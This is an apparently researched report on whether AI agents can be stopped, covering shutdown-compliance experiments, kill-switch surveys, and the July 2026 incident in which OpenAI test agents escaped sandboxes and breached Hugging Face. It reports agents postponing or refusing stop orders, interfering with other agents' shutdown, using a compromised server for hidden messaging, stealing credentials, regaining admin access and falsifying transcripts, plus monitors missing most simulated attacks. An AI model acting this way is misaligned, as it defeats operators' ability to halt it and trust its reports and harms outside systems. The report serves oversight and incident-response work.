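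The two figures for each collection often add up to less than 100 because some replies contain no decision. Fable 5 never defied an order on Terminal-Bench, but in 6 per cent of cases it did not register a stop. A garbled reply is noise to researchers studying resistance, but it poses the same problem as defiance for an operator waiting for the agent to confirm that it has stopped.

The zero results are also weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. Gemini gave no non-compliant replies in nearly 3,000 SWE-chat tests, but these came from only 50 sessions, and tests from the same session resemble one another. If each session counts as one trial, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 6 per cent of such sessions would produce any non-compliance.

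### Six ways to give the order

The wording of the request mattered a great deal. This table gives the percentage of non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench, where the differences were largest.

| Request | Qwen | DeepSeek | Kimi | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5.6-Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stop: stop now, please | 3.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Managerial intervention: a human overseer has requested an emergency halt | 8.6 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
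| Production incident: another system is down and needs the resources | 27.5 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Scheduled shutdown: a scheduler has issued a shutdown signal | 16.8 | 11.0 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Task cancellation: the team no longer wants the work | 2.3 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Token-budget warning: the agent has used 95 per cent of its allowance | 11.4 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

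Task cancellation produced the least non-compliance in all three collections. It is the only request that removes the reason for finishing, because nobody will use the work. The ranking of the other requests varied between collections. Qwen did not comply with 3.5 per cent of direct stop requests on Terminal-Bench and 18.2 per cent on SWE-chat.

The timing of the stop order also mattered, again without a consistent pattern. On SWE-bench, the overall rate rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle. A company that tests its agent with one message at one point in one kind of job could easily get a result that doesn't hold for other messages, points or jobs.

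### What the signature check changes

Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran the six requests as plain text that the model could not verify. They reported non-compliance rates on Terminal-Bench of 47.5 per cent for Qwen and 23 per cent for Fable 5, compared with 11.7 per cent and zero after they added the check.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a reply with no decision as non-compliant in the plain-text runs but not in the main runs. A fairer comparison counts every reply that failed to register a stop. By that measure, Qwen failed 26 per cent of the time with the check and 47.5 per cent without it, and Fable 5 failed 6 per cent of the time with it and 23 per cent without. DeepSeek did worse with the check, failing 28.5 per cent of the time compared with 6.7 per cent without it. The format of the longer protocol may be the reason, because 20 per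 cent of DeepSeek's replies under that protocol contained no decision. The check therefore seems to help most models, though by less than the published comparison suggests, and a more complicated way of stopping an agent can cause failures of its own.

The team also hid the managerial request to stop in files and query results that the agent would read. The correct response was to carry on. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok in 15 and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12, while Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did. The models that obeyed genuine orders most reliably tended to be the easiest for an outsider to halt. At the invoice company, a supplier who wanted to delay a competitor's payment might only need to put a sentence in an invoice.

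The experiment does not show that signatures work against forgeries, though they are the obvious remedy. The planted requests came in runs without the check, and in the benchmark runs with the check, every signature a model asked about was genuine. Nobody has yet reported how these models respond when the controller tells them a signature is false.

### The reasons the models gave

A separate model sorted the non-compliant replies by their stated reason. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6 per cent). Most of those replies came from Qwen, which seldom used the check in such cases. On SWE-chat, the most common reason was that the task came first (25.8 per cent). On SWE-bench, just over half of the replies gave no reason, and the model went on working.

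Some replies suggest that the model misread the order. Kimi took one budget warning as a reason to apply its fix before the allowance ran out. In another test, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. An employee might do the same, but the operator should decide whether an agent finishes its work before it halts.

In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies, the model accepted the order and then chose "postpone", without asking for more time or mentioning unfinished work. These replies made up nearly half of the non-compliance with direct stops on SWE-chat, and almost all of that non-compliance came from Qwen. Qwen's 18.2 per cent rate of non-compliance with these stops probably reflects confusion about the commands as much as resistance.

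These labels describe what a model wrote, which may not be what caused its behaviour. Each reply also received only one label, even if it contained two reasons.

### Whether the tests looked like tests

Models can behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, so a low rate of non-compliance in tests may understate how often they would disobey in real use. Biyani and colleagues had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read a sample of the transcripts and estimate the probability that each came from an evaluation. These estimates measure how recognisable the tests were to an outside reader, but not how often the models under test recognised them.

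The judges recognised the benchmarks easily. Their average estimate that a transcript was a test was 0.92 for SWE-bench and 0.97 for Terminal-Bench before the request to stop appeared, and it barely changed afterwards. For SWE-chat, the average rose from 0.43 to 0.79 once the transcript included the request and the reply. The same judges gave an average of 0.81 to transcripts of genuine use from another collection, so by this measure the finished SWE-chat tests were about as convincing as real work.

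The rise from 0.43 to 0.79 is still a problem for anyone designing such tests, because it suggests that the shutdown exchange itself makes agents suspect a test. Requests that came later in a session raised less suspicion, perhaps because more real work came before them.

Overall non-compliance was 1.4 per cent in SWE-chat, compared with 0.8 per cent in SWE-bench and 3.6 per cent in Terminal-Bench. If recognising a test made models much more obedient, SWE-chat might be expected to have the highest rate. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because the collections also differ in their tasks and interfaces. A better experiment would use the same sessions and vary only the signs that they are a test.

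### When the order concerns another agent

A company may use one agent to supervise others, so it matters whether an agent will let another be shut down. According to Financial Express, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested this with 17 models in September 2026. Agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of the runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs.

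According to *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a report in the German trade publication etailment, the researchers told the agents only to examine their environment and gave them no job that a shutdown would interrupt. They wanted to rule out the possibility that agents interfered merely to finish their work. Neither press account gives rates for individual models, so the average could mean that most models interfered fairly often or that a few did so nearly every time.

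Interference almost disappeared when the agents had a task unrelated to the shutdown, etailment reports. The 38.3 per cent is therefore not an estimate for agents at work, and an agent busy matching invoices may be much less likely to interfere than one with nothing to do. But interference rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown, and a supervising agent's task may include shutting other agents down.

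### Disobedience or unclear orders

Sceptics argue that apparent resistance may be a model trying to reconcile unclear or conflicting instructions. A model told to finish a set of problems and to allow a shutdown cannot always do both. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the 2025 results are strong evidence of resistance when the request and the reasons for it are both clear. It also suggests that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Schlatter found that the strength and clarity of the instruction changed the models' behaviour, which supports the objection. The 97 per cent rate is harder to explain this way, because those models were explicitly told not to interfere.

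The newer designs remove some of the ambiguity. Knecht and her colleagues removed the competing task. They also tried explicitly banning interference, which reduced it but did not end it. ShutdownMod directly orders the model to stop, lets it verify the sender, and gives it a specific command for complying. In tests where the model had confirmed that the order was genuine, non-compliance was only about 0.3 per cent on SWE-bench, 0.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.1 per cent on SWE-chat. Because the models chose for themselves whether to check, these figures don't prove that checking made them obey.

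Even these low figures are somewhat ambiguous, because the instructions list postponing and refusing among the permitted replies. A model that postpones is arguably doing something its operator allows, and a company that wanted an unconditional stop would not offer that option. On SWE-chat, four-fifths of the non-compliant replies after a successful check were postponements.

The permitted replies can't explain the cases in which a model verified the order and then continued its task. Based on the published percentages, there were roughly 56 such cases among about 41,500 replies on the two benchmarks. So the objection explains much of the measured non-compliance, but not all of it. The remaining cases are rare for a single agent, but a company that runs thousands of agents would see them more often.

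### What a model's score leaves out

These experiments can show whether a model obeys an order, or refrains from interfering with another agent's shutdown, in a situation researchers have set up. This is useful for comparing models or checking whether an update has made one less obedient. The experiments cannot show that a particular company could stop its agent.

Suppose the invoice company uses a model with a perfect score. When ordered to stop, the model replies that it is stopping, which would count as a success in ShutdownMod and end the test. The score does not cover whether anyone on duty had the authority to send the order, or what happens afterwards to queued payments and delegated tasks. The agent may also have saved instructions in memory it shares with other agents. Lu points out that such material can affect other programs after the original run ends, and that if they have already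 acted on it, someone may have to stop their work too.

An operator may still be able to stop an agent that scores poorly. If Qwen ignored the order, the company could kill the harness and revoke the bank key. The score mainly measures how often it would have to do so. In the SWE-chat tests, 3.3 per cent of replies did not register a stop. If an operator sent the same message to 700 agents and that average rate held, about 23 would not confirm that they had stopped. The operator would have to identify those 23 and halt them another way.

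The experiments also leave out some kinds of resistance. ShutdownMod starts when the order arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to give one would score as fully compliant. ShutdownMod also tests only whether models put off stopping to pursue goals in their instructions, and a model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might behave worse. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* similarly distinguishes showing that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from showing that future systems will do so when the result would be catastrophic, and evidence for the first claim does not establish the second.

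All three collections also consist of software work, and nobody has reported comparable results for agents that pay invoices or answer customers. A company could produce its own results, because the method works with any recorded run and Biyani and colleagues have released their code. The company could cut up last month's invoice runs, insert an order to stop in the words its staff would use, and repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model.

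## What do organisations report about their ability to stop agents?

Most of the public evidence on whether organisations can stop their own agents comes from surveys published between December 2025 and July 2026. Their headline figures for organisations that cannot range from 23 to 79 per cent. The range is so wide partly because some surveyors asked whether a stop mechanism exists, others how confident people are in it, and a few whether anyone has tested it. Each survey comes from, or is backed by, an organisation that sells products or training in the area.

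### Respondents who do not know

ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors, security specialists and others who oversee companies' computer systems, polled more than 3,400 of these professionals worldwide. It asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. In the results, released in March, 56 per cent did not know, 32 per cent believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7 per cent thought it would take longer.

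A respondent who answered "do not know" may still work for an organisation that can stop an agent. For example, a privacy officer may not know how to do it, while an engineer in the same organisation could do it in a minute. Of the respondents who gave an estimate, about four in five chose an hour or less, but ISACA did not ask anyone to prove it. The question covered any AI system, including a simple chatbot, but only security incidents, so an invoice agent wrongly withholding money from a cleaning firm might not count.

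A respondent's lack of knowledge is still a problem if that person is on duty. ISACA's full results, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), show that 39 per cent of respondents also did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. A commentator in ISACA's newsletter argued that an organisation is less resilient than it looks on paper if it cannot quickly establish who may halt an AI process, when, and how fast.

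ISACA published its European results separately, and people sometimes confuse them with the global figures. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* covers 681 professionals who answered between 6 and 22 February. Of these, 59 per cent did not know how quickly they could halt a system, and 21 per cent said they could do so within half an hour. The 21 per cent is not comparable with the global 32 per cent, which is for a full hour. The European answers come from the same poll as the global ones, so they do not independently confirm the global result. The figures do not support ISACA's suggestion that a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour at most organisations, because most respondents outside the 21 per cent gave no time.

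ISACA sells training and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, and promotes them in its announcements of the global results.

### Executives who are not very confident

WRITER, which sells a platform for building and running agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees in the United States and Europe between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. Thirty-five per cent of the executives were not very confident that they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent that was causing financial or reputational damage.

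That 35 per cent might include executives who are fairly confident, depending on the answers WRITER offered. The cut-off a survey uses can change its result substantially. In ISACA's European poll, 42 per cent were confident that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI incident, but only 11 per cent were completely confident.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. In April, WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reported that 35 per cent admitted they "couldn't immediately" shut down an agent. This wording presented a doubt as an inability. Wondrasek (2026), in a software company's blog post, *The 35% Problem*, then reported that 35 per cent of organisations cannot shut down a rogue agent. He also called the survey's methodology unverified and dated the survey to April and May. WRITER has in fact published the survey's dates and the make-up of its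 sample, although outsiders cannot check the answers.

WRITER has published a second figure that is hard to reconcile with the first. *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) reports that 23 per cent of senior executives "can't stop a rogue agent". These executives may have chosen a more pessimistic answer to the same question, or WRITER may have asked a different question. The two accounts also list different countries, with Ireland and the Benelux countries in one and Australia in the other.

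The respondents' jobs may matter more than either discrepancy. WRITER's breakdown divides the sample about equally among human resources, finance, "CS", legal, marketing and sales, with no IT or security department. A finance director may well be the person who orders a stop, so her confidence affects how long she hesitates, but she is unlikely to know whether the revocation script still works.

### Organisations that have a kill switch

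Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling how organisations share private data, asked more directly whether respondents had a kill switch for agents. In its first survey, of 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders, 60 per cent said they had none. Kiteworks published the results in *Data Security and Compliance Risk* in December 2025.

Kiteworks surveyed 459 professionals in the second quarter of 2026 for its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in July. The report gives two different figures for the share of organisations that have deployed a kill switch. The figure is 30 per cent in the summary and a chart, but 21 per cent in the main findings.

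A note beside the chart defines the 30 per cent as organisations with a "formal documented capability" to terminate agents on demand. Kiteworks adds that these organisations may have a documented policy but no tested automation. For the 79 per cent, the text refers to an "automated mechanism", so the two figures may describe different things. Kiteworks compares both with the earlier 60 per cent as if all three measured the same thing, and so reports that the gap has grown by either 10 or 19 points, depending on the page.

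It may not have grown. All the respondents to the first survey had agents on their roadmap, whereas only 64 per cent of the organisations in the second had AI in production. Kiteworks calculated its percentages from all 459 respondents unless it noted otherwise, so an organisation with no AI to stop apparently counts as lacking a kill switch. Among organisations with AI in production, the share with a kill switch could therefore be as high as 47 per cent (30 ÷ 64), or 33 per cent on the lower figure (21 ÷ 64). These upper limits assume that every kill switch belongs to an organisation with AI in production.

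Kiteworks says its scores rest on specific controls, not on how mature respondents feel, but respondents report those controls themselves and do not always know their own systems. Without a colleague's help, 49 per cent could not identify the platform that manages their organisation's logs. While 33 per cent reported sending records of AI access to a central system, only 29 per cent reported generating such records, a result Kiteworks itself flags as illogical. Kiteworks suspects that some respondents described their organisation's intentions or policies. They could easily have done the same when asked about a kill switch, since many organisations will have written the procedure before building the mechanism.

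Kiteworks also discloses that it used AI to analyse the data and help write the report, and warns that this can introduce errors.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* described the 79 per cent as organisations without a tested capability to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks' figure covers only organisations that have not deployed a kill switch. ITPro's description would also include organisations that have deployed one but not tested it.

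### The 72 per cent of banks

The most misleading number came from a survey that printed its questions in full. For Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 230 US banking professionals answered in April 2026. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products and advice to banks, asked: "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" There were four possible answers:

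- regulatory reporting for AI failures, which 37.83 per cent chose;
- model kill-switch protocols, which 34.35 per cent chose;
- customer remediation and adversarial attack preparedness, which together drew the remaining 28 per cent.

Wolters Kluwer added the first two to get 72.17 per cent. American Banker presented this as a missing capability in its headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, although the article describes the question correctly. The press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026) also reworded the result, describing the 34.35 per cent as people who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

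Bankers had to name the weakest of four areas, so their answers do not show whether their arrangements in any area were adequate. A banker whose institution had excellent arrangements in all four still had to choose one, and a banker with no kill switch could have chosen regulatory reporting if that was worse. If everyone had picked at random, any two answers would have drawn about half of the responses, so a combined 72 per cent for two answers is less striking than it looks.

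About 79 of the 230 bankers surveyed consider stopping a model to be their bank's weakest point in responding to an AI incident. Bankers chose this answer more often than they would have by chance, which suggests that it worries many of them. It remains unknown how many banks could stop a model.

### Whether anyone has tested the stop

Only two of the surveys give figures on testing. Kiteworks reports that 23 per cent of organisations with AI in production have never tested their ability to terminate an agent. The other 77 per cent cannot all have tested a formal kill switch, because at most 47 per cent of these organisations have one, by the higher of Kiteworks' own figures. Many of the 77 per cent must have given another answer, such as that they have no kill switch, or had a looser kind of stop in mind. Kiteworks does not print the question or the full set of answers, so nobody can work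 out how many organisations have run a test.

The same survey also covers the ability to revoke third parties' access. The company in the invented audit failed to do this when an outside service kept changing its supplier records. Nineteen per cent of organisations had never tested this ability. Some of the others had tested it only while responding to a real incident, including 35 per cent of those in North America and half of the 54 in the Middle East and Africa.

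The other figure is 30 per cent, the share of respondents who said their organisations had "robust, fully tested" means of rolling back harmful agent actions. It comes from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which announced a study of 804 senior decision-makers in nine countries. Their organisations all had agents in operation and annual revenue of at least $500 million. They answered between December 2025 and January 2026, and the results were published in June.

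Rolling back an agent's changes is different from halting the agent. The invoice company could restore its supplier file from last night's copy while the outside service's agent kept overwriting it. The 30 per cent figure therefore covers only part of the problem, and it may leave out companies that tested their rollback and found it was not robust.

Forty-three per cent of the respondents also had recovery processes that did not cover all of their agents or all types of incident. Ninety-five per cent had targets for recovery time, but nearly half of those targets were informal or loosely defined, which makes it hard to tell from a drill whether a company has met them.

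Rubrik, which supported the study, sells a product for undoing agents' mistakes. It therefore has an interest in a low figure for this ability, though that doesn't make the 30 per cent wrong.

### How one company would answer

Suppose the invoice company had taken part in all of these surveys except the one for banks. It has a written procedure for shutting down its agent, an engineer who can kill the harness, and an identity team that can revoke access within fifteen minutes, but it has never held a drill.

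The company's compliance manager tells Kiteworks that it has a documented capability, which places it among the 30 per cent that are equipped. The finance director, who has never seen anyone use the procedure, tells WRITER that she is fairly confident, which may place her among the worried 35 per cent. When ISACA asks how long a halt would take, the internal auditor does not know, but the engineer would have answered "within 60 minutes". Economist Enterprise counts the company among the 70 per cent without robust, tested rollback. All of these answers are honest, but none would reveal that the outside service's agent will keep working after the stop.

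The table sorts the main figures by what they record.

| Survey | Figure | What it records | What the surveyor or sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, global | 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, and 32% believed within an hour | Confidence | AI training and credentials |
| ISACA, global | 39% did not know whether a documented shutdown process existed | Having a stop, as far as the respondent knew | As above |
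| ISACA, Europe | 59% did not know how quickly, and 21% said within half an hour | Confidence | As above |
| Kiteworks, December 2025 | 60% lacked a kill switch | Having a stop | Data security software |
| Kiteworks, July 2026 | 70% or 79% lacked a kill switch | Having a stop | As above |
| Kiteworks, July 2026 | 23% of those with AI in production had never tested termination | Testing | As above |
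| WRITER | 35% of executives were not very confident they could stop a rogue agent | Confidence | An agent platform |
| WRITER | 23% of executives "can't stop" one | Unclear | As above |
| Wolters Kluwer | 34% of bankers felt least prepared on kill-switch protocols | Relative weakness, which is closest to confidence | Compliance products and advice |
| Economist Enterprise | 30% had robust, fully tested rollback | Testing, but of undoing actions | Rollback for agents (Rubrik) |

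No row contains a test result. Even the organisations that claim to have tested something did not report how long the stop or rollback took, what was still running afterwards, or how often the attempt failed.

### What developers and vendors publish

According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI monitor now reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work (their chain of thought) and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

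At OpenAI, a responder who is still unsure after half an hour has to pause the agent. This means somebody has to justify letting the agent continue, rather than justify stopping it as in many organisations. This default is the rule's strength, because it should help reduce the hesitation that accounts for so much of the time taken to stop an agent in other settings.

An agent can still do a lot in thirty minutes. If responders used the full half hour, an agent making 40 tool calls a minute would make 1,200 more, and 700 such agents would make 840,000. The limit also covers only the decision, so detecting the problem, sending the command and ending any remaining activity would take additional time. OpenAI's stated goal is to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait for a decision in those cases.

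OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, even 30 minutes of deliberation would have left staff most of a day to intervene. But this is the company's own judgement after the event, and it covers only detection. Staff might not have recognised the alarm as genuine, and the pause might not have reached every agent. A monitor that relies on written reasoning may also miss an agent whose reasoning gives no sign of what it is doing.

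Anthropic has published test results, again for detection. According to Axios, the company's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes automated monitoring that can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. The company tested the monitor in ten trials on 40 simulated attacks. Twenty of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were detected in all ten.

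Anthropic describes this as catching 50 per cent of malicious behaviour, but that figure counts an attack as caught if the monitor noticed it at least once in ten tries. A real attack may happen only once. The monitor caught 12 of the 40 attacks in some tries but not others, and its detection rate for each of those 12 could have been anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. Averaged over all 40, the chance of catching an attack on a single try was therefore between 23 and 47 per cent. The attacks may have been harder to spot than ordinary misbehaviour, so these rates don't necessarily apply to everyday use. Still, an operator who relied on this monitor to trigger a stop would have missed more than half of the attacks on average.

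METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The surveys lack this kind of outside check, but METR's test too concerned whether the system detects trouble, not how quickly people can end it.

Vendors mostly describe what their products do. MuleSoft, which belongs to the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Operators can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. These options should help operators avoid stopping more than necessary. MuleSoft also claims that the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it. Axios reports this claim without any test results.

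### No published drill

None of these surveys or company statements describes a stand-down drill with a date, a measured time and an outcome. Anthropic's monitoring trials come closest, with a defined number of attempts and a published failure rate, but nobody in them had to stop a working agent and check what remained. OpenAI's rule has a time limit, but the company has not said how long its responders have taken.

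A useful record could be very short. The invoice company might report that on 14 May, without warning the staff on duty, it ordered 30 working agents to stop, that the last delegated task ended 22 minutes later, and that two old tokens still worked when an outside tester tried them. A customer would learn more from that than from a "yes" to any of the survey questions.

Some organisations may have such records but keep them private, and even their own directors may not have seen them. Economist Enterprise found that only one in four organisations regularly reports to senior leadership on how well it recovers from cyber incidents.

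## What have real incidents shown about stopping AI systems?

Companies have had to stop AI systems during real incidents, and a few have published timelines. An incident can serve as an unplanned test if the record gives the times of the first harmful action, its detection, the decision to stop and the halt, and describes what happened afterwards. However, nobody sets a pass mark beforehand, and the companies involved write most of the record. The most detailed record covers July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Staff at the two companies tried to stop agents three times in two weeks, with very different results.

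### An alarm and no stop

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards, as developers often do in such tests, and intended the sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI later published a technical report with a table of about seventy events. Nearly all are actions by agents and only a handful are actions by staff, so the table gives much more detail about the misbehaviour than about how the agents were stopped.

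On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, a server meant to supply them with software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, a Saturday. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to pass messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

Detection had taken about a day, and OpenAI could then have stopped the agents because it ran the harness, the server and the accounts. The failure was in deciding whether to stop them. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack software, so an alarm about an attack may not seem like a reason to stop them.

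The agents carried on for another week, until the server went down under the load late on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found how far the compromise went. Once somebody had decided to act, it took hours to take the server offline, keep its storage as evidence, revoke the agents' credentials and get a rebuilt server running, which was done by 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC).

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the public internet again. Three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on 6 July, so the repair had closed the old route, but the agents found another. If OpenAI had tested the new server by replaying the known incident before restarting, as the US agencies' key practices suggest, the server would probably have passed that test.

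The stop also did not change the model. Revoking an agent's credentials does not undo what it learned in training. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the next message board had been in training while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI does not establish that they learned the behaviour there, but the agencies' advice on training-safe recovery addresses that possibility.

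An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board, along with forbidden internet access, around 26 May. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and it has since committed to clarifying who may decide to pause or end such activity.

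### Hugging Face stops an attack of unknown origin

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and first ran a command there at 16:07. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The time of that last action comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The time to stop was nearly 58 hours, counted from the first extraction of data.

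Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had already closed the weaknesses the agents used, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced credentials. None of these steps required the model to obey instructions, or required Hugging Face to have access to the harness or know which organisation was running it. The case is good evidence that a receiving system can by itself shut out an agent.

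Hugging Face had no single process to kill. According to noze, the agents ran a self-restarting fleet across eleven machines and sent it instructions through more than a hundred disposable addresses on public services. Cutting the network and rebuilding the machines dealt with all of these at once.

It is less clear how long Hugging Face took to notice. In its disclosure, the company credits AI-assisted detection with flagging the break-in by correlating separate signals. But noze reports, based on the later timeline, that several security tools produced signals and that nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was running. Both accounts can be true if the signals were correlated late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed it down.

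That time mattered, because a stop at the end of Saturday would have prevented more than a quarter of the recorded activity. The timeline covers roughly 17,600 actions from 9 July onwards, including the agents' preparations outside Hugging Face. Of these, 7,677 fell on the Saturday and 5,022 on the Sunday and Monday, when the agents copied source code. The damage could have been much worse, since the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to hacking challenges, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

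Hugging Face's actions may only partly explain why the attack ended. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that many of the runs ended early on 12 July, more than a day before the last action at Hugging Face. The investigators do not know why. If those runs had reached a time limit, for example, part of the decline in activity would not have resulted from anyone's decision to stop them.

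Hugging Face also had to find out which credentials the agents had taken. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25 per cent of them, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Revoking only those would have left the other three-quarters working. Hugging Face replaced credentials more widely as a precaution. It also analysed more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. The commercial models it tried first had refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A company that plans to use AI to trace what an agent leaves behind should check in a drill that its chosen model won't refuse the task.

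### OpenAI finds its own agents

On 17 July, after reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai (2026) reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report based partly on unnamed sources, that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any when asked.

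At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, just after five in the morning in San Francisco, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts inside OpenAI's research systems. This alarm, which was unrelated to Hugging Face, led OpenAI to the answer. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. A critic has faulted the US agencies' key practices for leaving records of account use off their list of things to monitor.

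The agents kept working in the meantime. By 14:43 they had stolen credentials, which they used to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At 15:59 they took control of the machine running their container, and at 16:48 one created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs, an agent solved the challenge it had been set. OpenAI's table has no entry for the decision to stop, so it doesn't show how much of the delay was spent investigating and how much was spent deciding.

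In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, ended six of the agents' workloads and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked further launches of ExploitGym. That day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Perez writes that OpenAI traced the attack four days later, which is correct counting from the public disclosure. OpenAI traced it a week after the agents' last action at Hugging Face and twelve days after they got back onto the internet.

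Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family, after staff found that it was still receiving a little traffic. OpenAI doesn't report that this copy did any harm, but it shows that the stop was not complete on 23 July. The first stop command came less than six hours after the alarm, and the last known copy was shut down ten days after the alarm.

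Material that agents leave behind can matter as much as a surviving copy of an agent. Some of the agents active on 19 July came from a different model and a separate test run. They regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left on the server. Ending the earlier runs had not removed this material, and a check for only live processes and valid tokens would have missed it.

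Stopping individual agents would probably have done little. METR reports that the successor to the agent that started the main message board gave out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to that successor, and they would still have had their tasks if an operator had stopped it. The investigators also found that agents had falsified about 7 per cent of the transcripts checked, in small ways, which is a reason to confirm a stop from other systems' records rather than the agents' own.

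Outsiders have checked OpenAI's account of its response less thoroughly than its account of the attack. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but METR and Redwood excluded OpenAI's investigation and remedies from their review. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

### A provider withdraws two models

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a government order, not because an agent had misbehaved. It had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers had access to it. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models, which led Anthropic to withdraw both from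 everyone. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic could act quickly because it had an explicit order rather than an alarm to interpret, and because it controlled the service customers used to reach the models. The evidence behind the order remains disputed. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

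A provider can halt thousands of customers' agents at once in this way, but only by cutting off the model. Customers lost the model, but their harnesses kept their credentials, and queued work could still go ahead. A harness set up to switch to another provider's model would have kept working. The stop also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to protect other systems.

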